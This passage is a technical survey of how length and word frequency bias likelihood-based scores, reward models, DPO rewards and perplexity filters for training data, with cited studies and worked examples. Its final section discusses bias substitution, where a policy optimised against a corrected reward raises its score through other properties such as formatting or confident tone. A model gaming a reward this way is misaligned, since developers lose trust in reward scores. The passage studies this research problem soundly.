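This β is a weight on word frequency and is unrelated to the β in DPO. Setting β = 1 and γ = 0 gives SLOR. A β below 1 corrects less for frequency. A positive γ raises the scores of short sentences relative to long ones, which partly reverses the division by length.

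One setting can't suit every model. In an invented example, two equally acceptable sentences have four tokens each, but one contains a rarer noun. The sentence with the rarer noun has a unigram log-probability of −36, and the other has −28. A small model predicts rare words poorly even in a helpful context, and gives the sentences log-probabilities of −24 and −16, so SLOR is correctly 3.0 for both. A larger model uses the context better and gives them −19 and −16. SLOR is then 4.25 for the sentence with the rarer noun and 3.0 for the other, so it rewards the rare word. With β = 0.375 and γ = 0, the larger model's two scores are equal again.

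To estimate β and γ, Tjuatja and colleagues fit a regression to human ratings of 1,450 English sentences from a linguistics journal. They used models from the open Pythia and OPT families. For the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, MORCELA's correlation with the ratings was up to 0.33 higher than that of the raw log-probability and up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's. Two groups of human raters correlated with each other at 0.86, and MORCELA closed 46 percent of the gap between SLOR and that figure. These results imply a correlation of about 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA.

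The best β was below 1 for every model and generally fell as models got larger, so SLOR overcorrects for frequency, and more so for better models. In a separate test on about 100 million tokens, larger Pythia models also predicted rare words in context better, which supports the explanation in the example. But γ contributed most of the gain. Learning β alone brought little or no improvement, while learning γ alone matched the full score for the smallest Pythia models.

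The method needs human ratings, and Tjuatja and colleagues warn that the exact values may change with more varied data. Someone who scores chatbot answers would have to refit β and γ on ratings of such answers. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) similarly suggests that whether to divide by length may depend on the kind of language people are judging.

Unigram counts are also hard to obtain, since they should come from the model's own training data, which few developers publish. Tjuatja and colleagues had the training data for Pythia, but they estimated OPT's word frequencies from text generated by OPT-30B, the largest OPT model they tested. Hu and colleagues used a public sample of web text instead.

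### When pairs need no length correction

PenLP, the compromise between a sum and an average, needs no frequency counts, and researchers usually set its exponent α to 0.8. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* compared it with the sum and the average on pairs of sentences that differ by one error. The table averages the accuracy of six models in each language:

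| Score | English pairs | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| PenLP (α = 0.8) | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| Average per token | 77.6% | 74.2% |

Scores that corrected more strongly for length did worse. One plausible reason is that an error sometimes adds a token. If a wrong word form splits into two tokens and the second is easy to predict, the total log probability still falls, but the average per token can rise. When two texts say the same thing at nearly the same length, there is little length bias to correct, and dividing by length adds a new problem.

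The same experiments tested another score, the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a sentence is acceptable. This score was robust to differences in length. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, it was right on 88.9 percent of the English pairs, compared with 77.1 percent for the raw sum and 88.6 percent for a majority vote of people. With the base version, it was right on only 73.6 percent, below the raw sum's 79.6, because that model had not learned to answer such questions.

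### Why matched pairs succeed where pooled scores fail

Raw probability does well on these pairs because each sentence serves as a control for the other. Hu and colleagues derive this from their account of probability as a product of message and grammar. For a correct sentence and its faulty partner, the log-probabilities are roughly

correct: log P(message)

faulty: log P(message) + log ε + constant

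where ε is the small chance that a writer makes an error. Subtracting one from the other removes the message, with its rare or common words, and leaves the cost of the error. Between two unrelated sentences, the messages differ and nothing cancels.

Suppose an error lowers a sentence's log-probability by 5 on average. Log-probability also varies between messages with a standard deviation of 10, and small differences within pairs add noise with a standard deviation of 6. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the correct sentence scores higher than the faulty sentence in its own pair about 80 percent of the time. It scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty sentence only 63 percent of the time, although the model's grammatical ability is the same in both comparisons.

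GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B were right on about 80 percent of matched pairs. When Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences, none of the five scores they tried, including raw log-probability and SLOR, separated correct sentences from faulty ones with an AUROC above 0.75. The two scores that divide by length did best. AUROC is the chance that a random correct sentence outranks a random faulty one, so this figure is comparable to the accuracy on matched pairs. The gap is modest for the best scores, so the corrections recover part of the benefit of matching.

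Sentence pairs can also be matched more or less closely in meaning. In the English data, differences in probability agreed less well with differences in human ratings as the two sentences grew further apart in meaning. The Chinese data showed no clear trend.

Pairs of chatbot answers are seldom this well matched, but a developer can borrow the design to measure how much a score depends on word frequency:

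1. Take a few hundred answers and replace some words with rarer synonyms, keeping the meaning and, where possible, the number of tokens.
2. Score both versions and average the change.
3. Compare this change with the typical score difference between a good answer and a bad one.
4. Have people compare a sample of the pairs, since some readers prefer plain words for good reasons.

The frequency effect can be ignored if the change in score is small compared with the usual difference between answers. It needs correcting if the change is large and people's own preferences don't show a similar change.

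### What DPO's reference model cancels

DPO's implicit reward already subtracts the answer's log-probability under the reference model, which is something like a prior. If a phrase's rarity makes it equally improbable under the trained model and the reference model, the effect of rarity cancels. Data filters that compare two models rely on the same cancellation.

However, the log-ratio cancels only the effects that the two models share. Suppose replacing a common word with a rare synonym lowers an answer's log-probability by 8 under the reference model. If it also falls by 8 under the policy, the reward stays the same. But if the chosen answers in the training data used plainer words, the policy may have learned to favor them, and the log-probability under the policy might fall by 9. The log-ratio then falls by 1 and, with DPO's β at 0.1, the reward falls by 0.1, which is more than the 0.08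 difference between the two kettle answers.

The cancellation also applies only to the reward. DPO's target policy is the reference model multiplied by an exponential of the reward, so the text it generates still reflects the reference model's bias toward common words. The bias also affects rankings based on the policy's probability alone, as in SimPO's reward.

### Word frequency in explicit reward models

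Explicit reward models don't add up token probabilities, but word frequency could still affect their scores. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and to similar questions about the best and worst thing. They then regressed the scores on each word's frequency in English.

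Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could create a false link between frequency and reward. The table therefore also gives the results after the researchers controlled for each word's sentiment. It counts the models, out of ten, that gave significantly higher scores to frequent words:

| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
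| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often, and suggest that it carries over from pretraining into reward models. The evidence is strongest for the "worst thing" question. For "best thing", sentiment accounted for most of the effect. Frequency doesn't dominate the rankings either, since one model placed "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, among its highest-scoring answers.

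### Value preferences from pretraining

The choice of base model affects which values a reward model favors, as well as how it treats common words. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used psychology word lists for "agency", which covers individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and "communion", which covers relationships ("love", "family"). Across 27 positively worded questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

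The same split appeared in the token probabilities of the underlying language models, even before instruction training. To compare two models directly, Christian and colleagues treated the log-ratio between them as an implicit reward. This ran into the same problem with very rare strings as PMI, because tokens that neither model would ever write had some of the largest log-ratios. They solved it by weighting each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, p and q:

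weighted score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the score is 0.35. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9 but the weighted score is almost zero. By this score, "Freedom" was the answer most distinctive of a small Llama model when compared with a small Gemma model. Among the answers distinctive of Gemma, "Love" ranked second to a pair of asterisks, the code for bold text, so a formatting habit affected the score more than the difference in values did. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

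The weighting suits a search through a whole vocabulary, but it would be a poor replacement for PMI when choosing an answer. In the bath example, "whirlpool bath" would score 0.016 and "bathtub" 0.47, so the more common wording would again have an advantage.

To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference pairs. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap in values between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. In runs of different sizes, roughly 100,000 pairs or more largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but didn't close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen.

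Other researchers' reward models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is, so neither family is wrong. But when the labels are identical, a difference in scores can't come from the people who supplied them. These experiments don't cover a DPO policy scored against its own reference model. That reward starts at zero for every answer because the two models are identical before training, so at first it contains no inherited preference. The policy's answers do reflect inherited preferences, since the policy starts with the reference model's probabilities. To see how much of a ranking comes from the base model, a developer can train models from two families on the same pairs and look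 at the answers on which they disagree.

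## Perplexity filters for training data

Before preference training, a language model learns from a large body of text, most of it from the web. Much of that text is spam, menus and broken pages, so developers discard part of it, and some use perplexity to decide which part. A filter scores each document alone, so the document's subject, style and length fully affect its score. Comparing two answers to the same prompt could cancel these effects. In most experiments, the documents most predictable to a model made the worst training data.

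### The choices in a filter

Building a perplexity filter takes four steps:

1. Choose a scoring model. It can be one trained on text of known quality or one trained on a sample of the corpus itself.
2. Compute the perplexity of each document, paragraph or fixed-length block.
3. Sort the results and set thresholds, either for the whole corpus or separately for each language or source.
4. Keep one band, which can be the lowest, the middle or the highest.

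The meaning of low perplexity depends on the scoring model. Under a model trained on Wikipedia, low perplexity is a good sign because it means the text reads like an encyclopedia. Under a model trained on the corpus itself, it is often a bad sign because it means the text is repetitive or resembles much of the rest of the corpus. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) describes the first kind of score as a test of whether text fits the curated collection and the second as closer to an estimate of difficulty.

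Some developers remove examples with either very low or very high perplexity. *SynthCoder* (2025) discards the 5 percent of its code-completion examples with the lowest perplexity, because the model has probably learned them already, and the 5 percent with the highest, because more of them contain errors. It builds a separate training set for each family of base models, since an example familiar to one family can be unfamiliar to another.

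The unit of text being scored determines how much length affects perplexity. A neural model predicts the start of a document poorly because it has little context there. Suppose the first 50 tokens have an average negative log-probability of 5 and all later tokens one of 3. A document of 100 tokens then has a perplexity of 55, and one of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 22, although the writing is equally predictable throughout. The effect almost vanishes if the scoring model uses only the previous few tokens as context.

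Averages over short texts also vary more. If the log-probabilities of single tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 3, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 100-token documents and about 0.1 across 1,000-token documents. Short documents therefore fall at both extremes more often, so a filter that keeps the middle band favors long ones.

*When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids both effects by joining all documents and cutting the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens. The drawback is that a sequence may contain the end of one document and the start of another. A developer who prefers to score whole documents can also score just the first 200 tokens of each and count how many documents change bands.

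### CCNet and the Wikipedia score

The best-known filter of this kind is part of *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), a pipeline that Facebook built for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The pipeline first removes duplicate paragraphs, which make up 70 percent of the text, and identifies each page's language. For pages in 48 languages, it then computes perplexity with a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia text in the same language. A 5-gram model predicts each token from the four before it. Finally, it splits each language's pages by perplexity into three equal parts called head, middle and tail, with the lowest perplexity in the head.

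Wenzek and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language because perplexities are hard to compare across languages. Their English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as their Gujarati model, and they suspect that such differences, more than differences in page quality, explain why the perplexity distributions differ so much. Separate thresholds prevent the filter from discarding most of a language's pages because its Wikipedia is small, but they also put a third of each language's pages in the tail, regardless of their overall quality.

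Wenzek and colleagues found perplexity a fairly good proxy for quality. Journalism and other well-written text landed in the head, and lists of keywords had high perplexity. But some valid text, including blog comments that resemble speech and specialist forums full of jargon, landed in the tail because its vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's. They decided not to remove anything based on the score because some of this text could be useful for particular applications.

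To test whether the parts differ in usefulness, they trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, on each part. In English, accuracy on word analogies was 77.9 percent for the head, 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail. In Polish, it was 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9 percent. This is decent evidence that the tail contains more noise, but a word-analogy test can't show what a large model loses when forums and comments are left out of its training data.

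Other developers did use the score to discard text. Marion and colleagues cite two projects that treated high-perplexity text as unnatural language and removed it, using Wikipedia as the standard. Researchers still use the partition. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) includes six mixtures of the tail with the other two parts among its examples of realistic data-filtering choices.

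### Which pages a Wikipedia filter penalizes

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whose writing such filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page and used these pages to identify each site's topic and region and, for individuals' sites, the creator's occupation or other social role. They then applied ten filters, including CCNet's Wikipedia perplexity filter, to other pages from the same sites.

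The perplexity filter and a language detector ranked topics similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This surprised the researchers, because the first is meant to judge quality and the second only to recognize English. Topics such as fashion and online shopping scored poorly on several filters. Many of their pages with low English scores listed product names and specifications, and probably relied on pictures to convey the rest. A low score can therefore mean that a page has little running prose, whether or not it is useful.

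Language detectors can also discard English pages from regions where English is not the main language, partly because the detectors assume that a page has only one language. A perplexity filter may do the same, but the correlation of 0.86 compares topics and not regions, so it doesn't establish this. The study doesn't classify pages by dialect either. CCNet's report about speech-like comments suggests a risk for dialects that people write mainly in informal settings, and a developer can test for it directly:

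1. Collect several hundred documents in each dialect, and have readers who know the dialect remove the spam.
2. Record each document's length and topic.
3. Compute the share of each group that the filter keeps, comparing documents of similar length and topic.
4. Repeat with a second scoring model. If one group's share changes sharply, the filter is responding to that model's familiarity with the dialect.

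### Perplexity and rated quality

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct comparison with quality. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two texts had the better writing style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value or required more expertise. They then trained a smaller model on 250,000 comparisons for each criterion and used it to rate a large corpus.

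Across a million sequences, the rank correlation between these ratings and the log-likelihood under Llama 2 7B ranged from 0.50 for writing style to −0.02 for required expertise. Predictable text thus tends to be better written, but predictability is almost unrelated to how advanced the text is. Texts with low ratings had a wide range of likelihoods, which makes sense because useless text can be easy to predict, like repeated slogans, or hard to predict, like scrambled characters. The correlation with human ratings of writing style may be lower than 0.50, since these ratings come from a language model and model judges can favor predictable text.

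Of the four qualities, writing style is the one that perplexity tracks best, but it was the least useful for selecting training data. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, selected from 260 billion, and tested them on ten tasks. Average accuracy was 44.9 percent with random selection, 45.0 percent when sampling favored well-written text, and 46.7 percent when it favored text with high educational value.

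### Which band trains the better model

Marion and colleagues tested the bands on 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl, after ordinary rules had removed the worst pages. They kept between 10 and 70 percent of the text from the bottom, middle or top of the perplexity ranking, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection. The middle band generally worked best and the lowest-perplexity band worst. The difference was greater with larger scoring models. When a 52-billion-parameter model scored the text, training on the middle half gave a test perplexity 0.97 percent lower than training on everything.

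That gain is small, and at larger scale perplexity doesn't account for all of it. When Marion and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, some models trained on random subsets also beat those trained on the full corpus, though models trained on subsets selected by perplexity did better.

Ankner and colleagues used actual tasks instead. They scored two corpora with a model of only 125 million parameters, kept half of each, and trained models with 1 billion parameters for the same number of tokens. The Pile is a mixture of 22 sources, including code, scientific papers and legal text, while Dolma comes mostly from web pages. The scores are average accuracies on 33 tasks, adjusted so that 0 corresponds to guessing and 100 to perfect answers:

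| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Keeping the lowest-perplexity band worked worst for both corpora, but the best band differed between them. Using Dolma's best setting on the Pile would have made the model slightly worse than not filtering. For models with 3 billion parameters, filtering with each corpus's best band raised the score from 18.63 to 20.67 on the Pile and from 19.20 to 19.79 on Dolma. With five times as much training, the billion-parameter model kept most of its gain on the Pile (1.74 points) but only about half of it on Dolma (0.84 points).

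Ankner and colleagues also found that test perplexity is a poor way to judge a filter. Filtering the Pile raised the billion-parameter model's task score by 1.89 points but worsened its perplexity on ordinary Pile text from 7.83 to 8.51. A filter changes the mixture of text, so a model trained on the filtered text predicts the original mixture less well. It is therefore hard to infer gains in ability from the improvements in test perplexity that Marion and colleagues report.

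### Sorting by kind of text

The results on the Pile may reflect its mixture of sources as much as the quality of individual documents. Keeping the high-perplexity half nearly doubled the share of two web collections and cut the shares of code, scientific papers and medical articles to a third or less. Code tokens are easy to predict because so much code follows fixed patterns. A single perplexity threshold for all sources mostly separates kinds of text, because their typical perplexities differ widely. In *DataMan* (2025), a model trained on randomly selected text had a perplexity of 2.97 on code, 5.26 on scientific papers, 13.05 on books and 13.82 on one collection of web pages.

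This would also explain where the filtered models improved. The tests are mostly questions in ordinary language, so more web text probably helps. But on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and algorithms, filtering lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 4.88 to 2.91 on the Pile and from 4.40 to 3.30 on Dolma.

Wettig and colleagues applied the filter within each source, which kept the mixture the same, and both extremes then did worse than random selection. The model trained on the lowest-perplexity text scored 41.7 percent and the one trained on the highest scored 43.5, against 44.9 for random text. This suggests that the shift between sources produced much of the gain on the Pile. The comparison isn't exact, because Wettig and colleagues kept only about 12 percent of the text and didn't test a middle band. *DataMan* reports the same order for test perplexity, where lower is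 better, with 16.04 for the lowest band, 11.34 for the highest and 10.75 for random text.

### How much word frequency explains

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, asked whether a filter needs a language model. They cut Dolma into blocks of 512 tokens and looked up each token's frequency in the corpus. For each block, they computed the average log frequency and the standard deviation of the frequencies, and they discarded the blocks whose values were furthest from the median. The average, used here as a score, is the same word-frequency term that SLOR subtracts from a sentence's score.

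The next table compares this filter with one that keeps blocks of middling perplexity. Each filter kept half of the text, and the scores are again adjusted for guessing:

| Filter | Average, 1.5 billion parameters | Symbolic problems, same model | Average, 137 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 13.22 | 4.96 |
| Perplexity | 8.22 | 7.91 | 5.26 |
| Word frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 | 6.65 |

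The word-frequency filter had the higher average score for both model sizes. It took 15 minutes on ordinary processors, while the perplexity filter took 216 GPU hours. When the average-frequency and perplexity filters each discarded the most extreme 10 percent of blocks, nearly half of those blocks were the same. Much of the text that a perplexity filter removes therefore has an unusual mixture of common and rare tokens, which a filter can detect without modeling how words fit together. All the scores are low, so it is uncertain whether the ranking would hold for much larger models.

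The perplexity filter again did the most harm on symbolic problems. But when Seo and colleagues filtered a corpus that was nearly all code, the larger model's score on these problems rose from 9.51 without a filter to 11.21 with the perplexity filter, while the smaller model's score fell slightly, from 10.15 to 9.82. These results partly support the idea that the filter does harm on mixed corpora because it discards code as a group.

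Another experiment by Seo and colleagues isolates familiarity. They added Chinese Wikipedia articles to the English corpus and counted how many fell among the 10 percent of documents with the most extreme average word frequency. When the Chinese text amounted to 1 percent of the English, nearly all of the articles fell in that group. Above 20 percent, they did so about as often as expected by chance. The articles' quality stayed the same while their share of the corpus changed. Seo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a few pages. A developer who wants to preserve minority languages, however, has a reason to filter each language separately, as CCNet does.

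### ScalingFilter's comparison of two models

Instead of scoring a document with one model, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, compare how well a small and a large model predict it:

quality factor = perplexity under the small model / perplexity under the large model

The logarithm of this ratio is the average log-probability per token under the large model minus that under the small one. It has the same form as an average log-ratio, with the small model as the reference, so whatever both models find equally easy or difficult cancels. With invented perplexities, three pages might compare as follows:

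| Page | Small model | Large model | Quality factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice | 4 | 3.9 | 1.03 |
| Clear explanation of tides | 30 | 20 | 1.50 |
| Random characters | 900 | 850 | 1.06 |

The cookie notice has the lowest perplexity, but the explanation has the highest quality factor because it is the only text with structure that a large model can use for prediction and a small model cannot.

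Li and colleagues derive the score from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as it grows:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. α and β determine how a developer should divide a larger computing budget between a bigger model and more text. Earlier experiments by Bi and others had found that with better data, more of the budget should go to the bigger model. Li and colleagues show that, in the formula, this means the loss falls faster as the model grows, so the gap between a small and a large model is larger.

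The derivation suggests, but does not prove, that the score measures quality. It holds A and the sum α + β fixed, although these can also change with the data. The evidence from Bi and others covers a few whole datasets, while the filter scores single documents. A large model also memorizes more than a small one, so a page that appeared many times in the training data could score high on the quality factor from familiarity alone.

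In the main test, Li and colleagues used versions of GPT-2 with 124 and 774 million parameters to filter text from Common Crawl. Each filter kept 70 percent of the documents, and a new model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens of the result. The table also gives a measure of diversity, which is higher when the meanings of 10,000 sampled documents differ more:

| Filter | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Diversity |
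|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 48.18% | 52.50 |
| Middle 70 percent by perplexity | 50.15% | 50.03 |
| Classifier trained on curated text | 50.65% | 53.99 |
| ScalingFilter | 51.27% | 54.73 |

ScalingFilter was the most accurate of the four, and unlike the perplexity filter it didn't reduce diversity. But it beat the perplexity filter by only 1.12 points, and much of that lead depends on which two models are compared. When Li and colleagues trained the two scoring models on unfiltered web text instead of using GPT-2, accuracy fell to 50.30 percent, barely above the perplexity filter's. With scoring models of 335 and 774 million parameters, accuracy was 49.99 percent. Comparing two models removes some of the effect of familiarity, but the result still depends on what the models were trained on. Li and colleagues also say that the score may miss factual errors and social biases, and that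 they don't know how well it works in other languages.

### Correlating perplexity with benchmark scores

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, use many models at once. They ask whether the models that predict a website well are also the ones that do well on a chosen benchmark:

1. Compute the loss of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 web domains, in bits per byte so that different tokenizers don't matter.
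2. Within each domain, rank the models by loss.
3. For every pair of models, subtract the loss rank of the one with the better benchmark score from that of the other, and add up the differences. This total is the domain's score.
4. Take all the text from the domain with the highest score, then from the next, until there is enough.
5. Train a simple classifier to recognize text like the selected text, and use it to choose individual pages.

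Suppose three models get 70, 60 and 50 percent on a benchmark. On a cooking forum, their losses are 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. These rank the models in the same order as the benchmark, so the forum scores 4. On a catalog of product codes, the losses are 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. The best model is the worst predictor there, and the catalog scores −2. The forum would still score 4 if every model's loss on it doubled, so difficulty that affects all the models equally can't influence the selection, whether it comes from short pages or rare words.

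Thrush and colleagues first tested the method on models with 160 million parameters and eight benchmarks, four of them translations of one reading task. On each benchmark, they ranked seven approaches to data selection, with 1 as the best. The average rank was 1.75 for perplexity correlations and 3.75 for no selection. A strong hand-built classifier averaged 3.75 with its usual English filter but 1.375 when they matched the language filter to each benchmark by hand.

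They also announced in advance a second set of experiments, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and 22 benchmarks. On a raw collection of web text, the method beat the hand-built classifier, and its advantage grew with model size. On a collection that other developers had already filtered extensively, it brought no benefit. A developer could have predicted this from the correlations before starting a training run. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 across domains in the raw collection, but most of those in the filtered one lay between 0.29 and 0.33, too close together to distinguish the domains well.

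The method replaces one standard of quality with another, since it uses the benchmark to judge which text is valuable. An excellent site about local history may score poorly if no benchmark question depends on it. The correlations also come from existing models that differ in both size and training data, so a high correlation doesn't prove that training on a domain causes better results. Thrush and colleagues found that their predictions were less accurate for models with unusual training data.

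### Filters for preference pairs

Developers also use likelihood-derived scores to clean preference data. PerpCorrect, a method from 2024, looks for pairs in which someone may have confused the chosen and rejected answers. It first trains a model on a small set of pairs with reliable labels. It then computes, for every other pair,

difference = log perplexity of the chosen answer − log perplexity of the rejected answer

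If the chosen answer has a much higher perplexity than the rejected one, the method swaps the labels. Other filters use the implicit reward margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. They either treat a negative margin as a sign of a wrong label or keep only the pairs with the largest margins.

In the kettle example, such filters can give conflicting results. Suppose a person chose the short answer A. Its log perplexity is 0.3 higher than B's, so a perplexity filter with a threshold below 0.3 would swap the labels, even though B's wording was already more familiar before any preference training. The implicit reward margin of −0.08 also favors B, but dividing each log-ratio by its answer's length makes the margin positive, which favors A.

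Length affects margins even in correctly labeled pairs. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so pairs of long answers tend to have larger margins, and a filter that keeps the largest margins favors them. Selecting by reward can also widen the length gap within pairs, as it did in the pairs that DICE built from a model's own answers.

A developer can check for this by counting how often the chosen answer is the longer one, before and after filtering. For example, if the share rises from 55 to 70 percent, the filter has strengthened the preference for length already in the labels. Keeping the same fraction of pairs at each difference in length prevents the shift. If the filter swaps labels, the developer can compare the number of swaps toward the longer answer with the number toward the shorter one, and have people reread a sample of each.

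## Checking whether a correction removed the bias or moved it

After correcting a score for length, a developer usually remeasures its correlation with length. A correlation near zero is weak evidence of success if it comes from the data used to fit the correction, because least squares always leaves residuals with no linear correlation with length in those data, whatever caused the original trend. A policy trained on the corrected score writes new answers, and it may raise the score through other properties, such as formatting or a confident tone. Bias substitution occurs when suppressing one confound makes optimization exploit another.

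### A correction that worked only on average

Lamparth and colleagues retested the local regression of Huang and colleagues on five explicit reward models. Each model chose the highest-scoring of 64 answers to a prompt, with and without the correction. On general instructions from AlpacaEval, the correction cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the answers. Within prompts, however, the average absolute correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

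The table gives each model's within-prompt correlation before and after the correction. The length-controlled win rate compares the answers chosen with the correction to those chosen without it. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Correlation, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
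| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The correction reduced the length dependence of DeBERTa, the oldest model. The other four ended up favoring short answers to general instructions and long answers to math problems. The pooled trend probably reflects differences between prompts. If questions that call for long answers get higher scores overall, the fitted slope is too steep for comparing answers to the same question. In math, harder problems may get longer answers and lower scores, so subtracting the pooled trend would reward longer answers. Most effects on quality were small, and Lamparth and colleagues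 used one default setting without tuning it.

They also tested a correction from *One Bias After Another*, a March 2026 study that shares three authors with theirs. The correction finds and removes the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones. On AlpacaEval, it moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five models, and four of them then chose better answers. But the Allen Institute model's win rate fell to 46.2 percent even though its correlation shrank from −0.061 to −0.011. A within-prompt correlation near zero therefore doesn't guarantee better choices.

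### Success, substitution and overcorrection

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy optimized for the original score with one optimized for the corrected score. They ask whether the average true quality of the answers changed, and whether any unwanted property other than the targeted one changed:

| Average quality | Other unwanted properties stay the same | Another unwanted property changes |
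|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Any change in another unwanted property, even a decrease, counts as moving the bias. This definition is broader than the everyday idea of a bias moving elsewhere, so a developer should record whether each property increased or decreased. The outcome can also depend on which dataset the developer used to fit the correction.

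Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, each answer has three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality and are uncorrelated in the test set. The score is the sum of the three, and the correction removes length from it.

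The proof then considers four reference models that differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their answers. Removing length from the score changes the best policy's average confidence by minus the first correlation divided by β, and its average quality by minus the second divided by β. With β = 1, this gives

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
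|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The score, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so the test-set results are too. The outcomes differ because a policy no longer rewarded for length also loses whatever tends to come with length in its reference model's answers.

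The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective and that the test answers aren't sampled from the reference model. If the answers are sampled from it and β is known, a developer can weight each one by exp(score / β) to estimate what the optimized policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when that policy gives high probability to answers the reference model rarely produces.

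The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, so test sets may still be informative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and others optimized policies against ten reward models. The models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning.

A second theorem states that measuring quality and all the listed properties on both policies' answers is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but measuring quality and making the list complete are hard in practice.

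### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that had enough evidence to establish success in this sense. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the retest above. Another twelve reported better answers from the corrected policy but did not measure enough other properties to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen, including SimPO and SamPO, did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

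R-DPO is among the five because of one disputed result. On TL;DR summaries with β = 0.05, the length penalty lowered the win rate from about 56 percent to about 45 percent. Park and colleagues called the difference statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. With 256 answers per model, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence in a single planned comparison. But it was the largest of the differences across several settings, and GPT-4's preference for longer answers may have contributed to it.

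The survey shows that the evidence is incomplete, not that the 30 corrections moved a bias. Its standard is also demanding, since few researchers studying length have a reason to measure confidence or flattery.

### A length penalty that lowered factual accuracy

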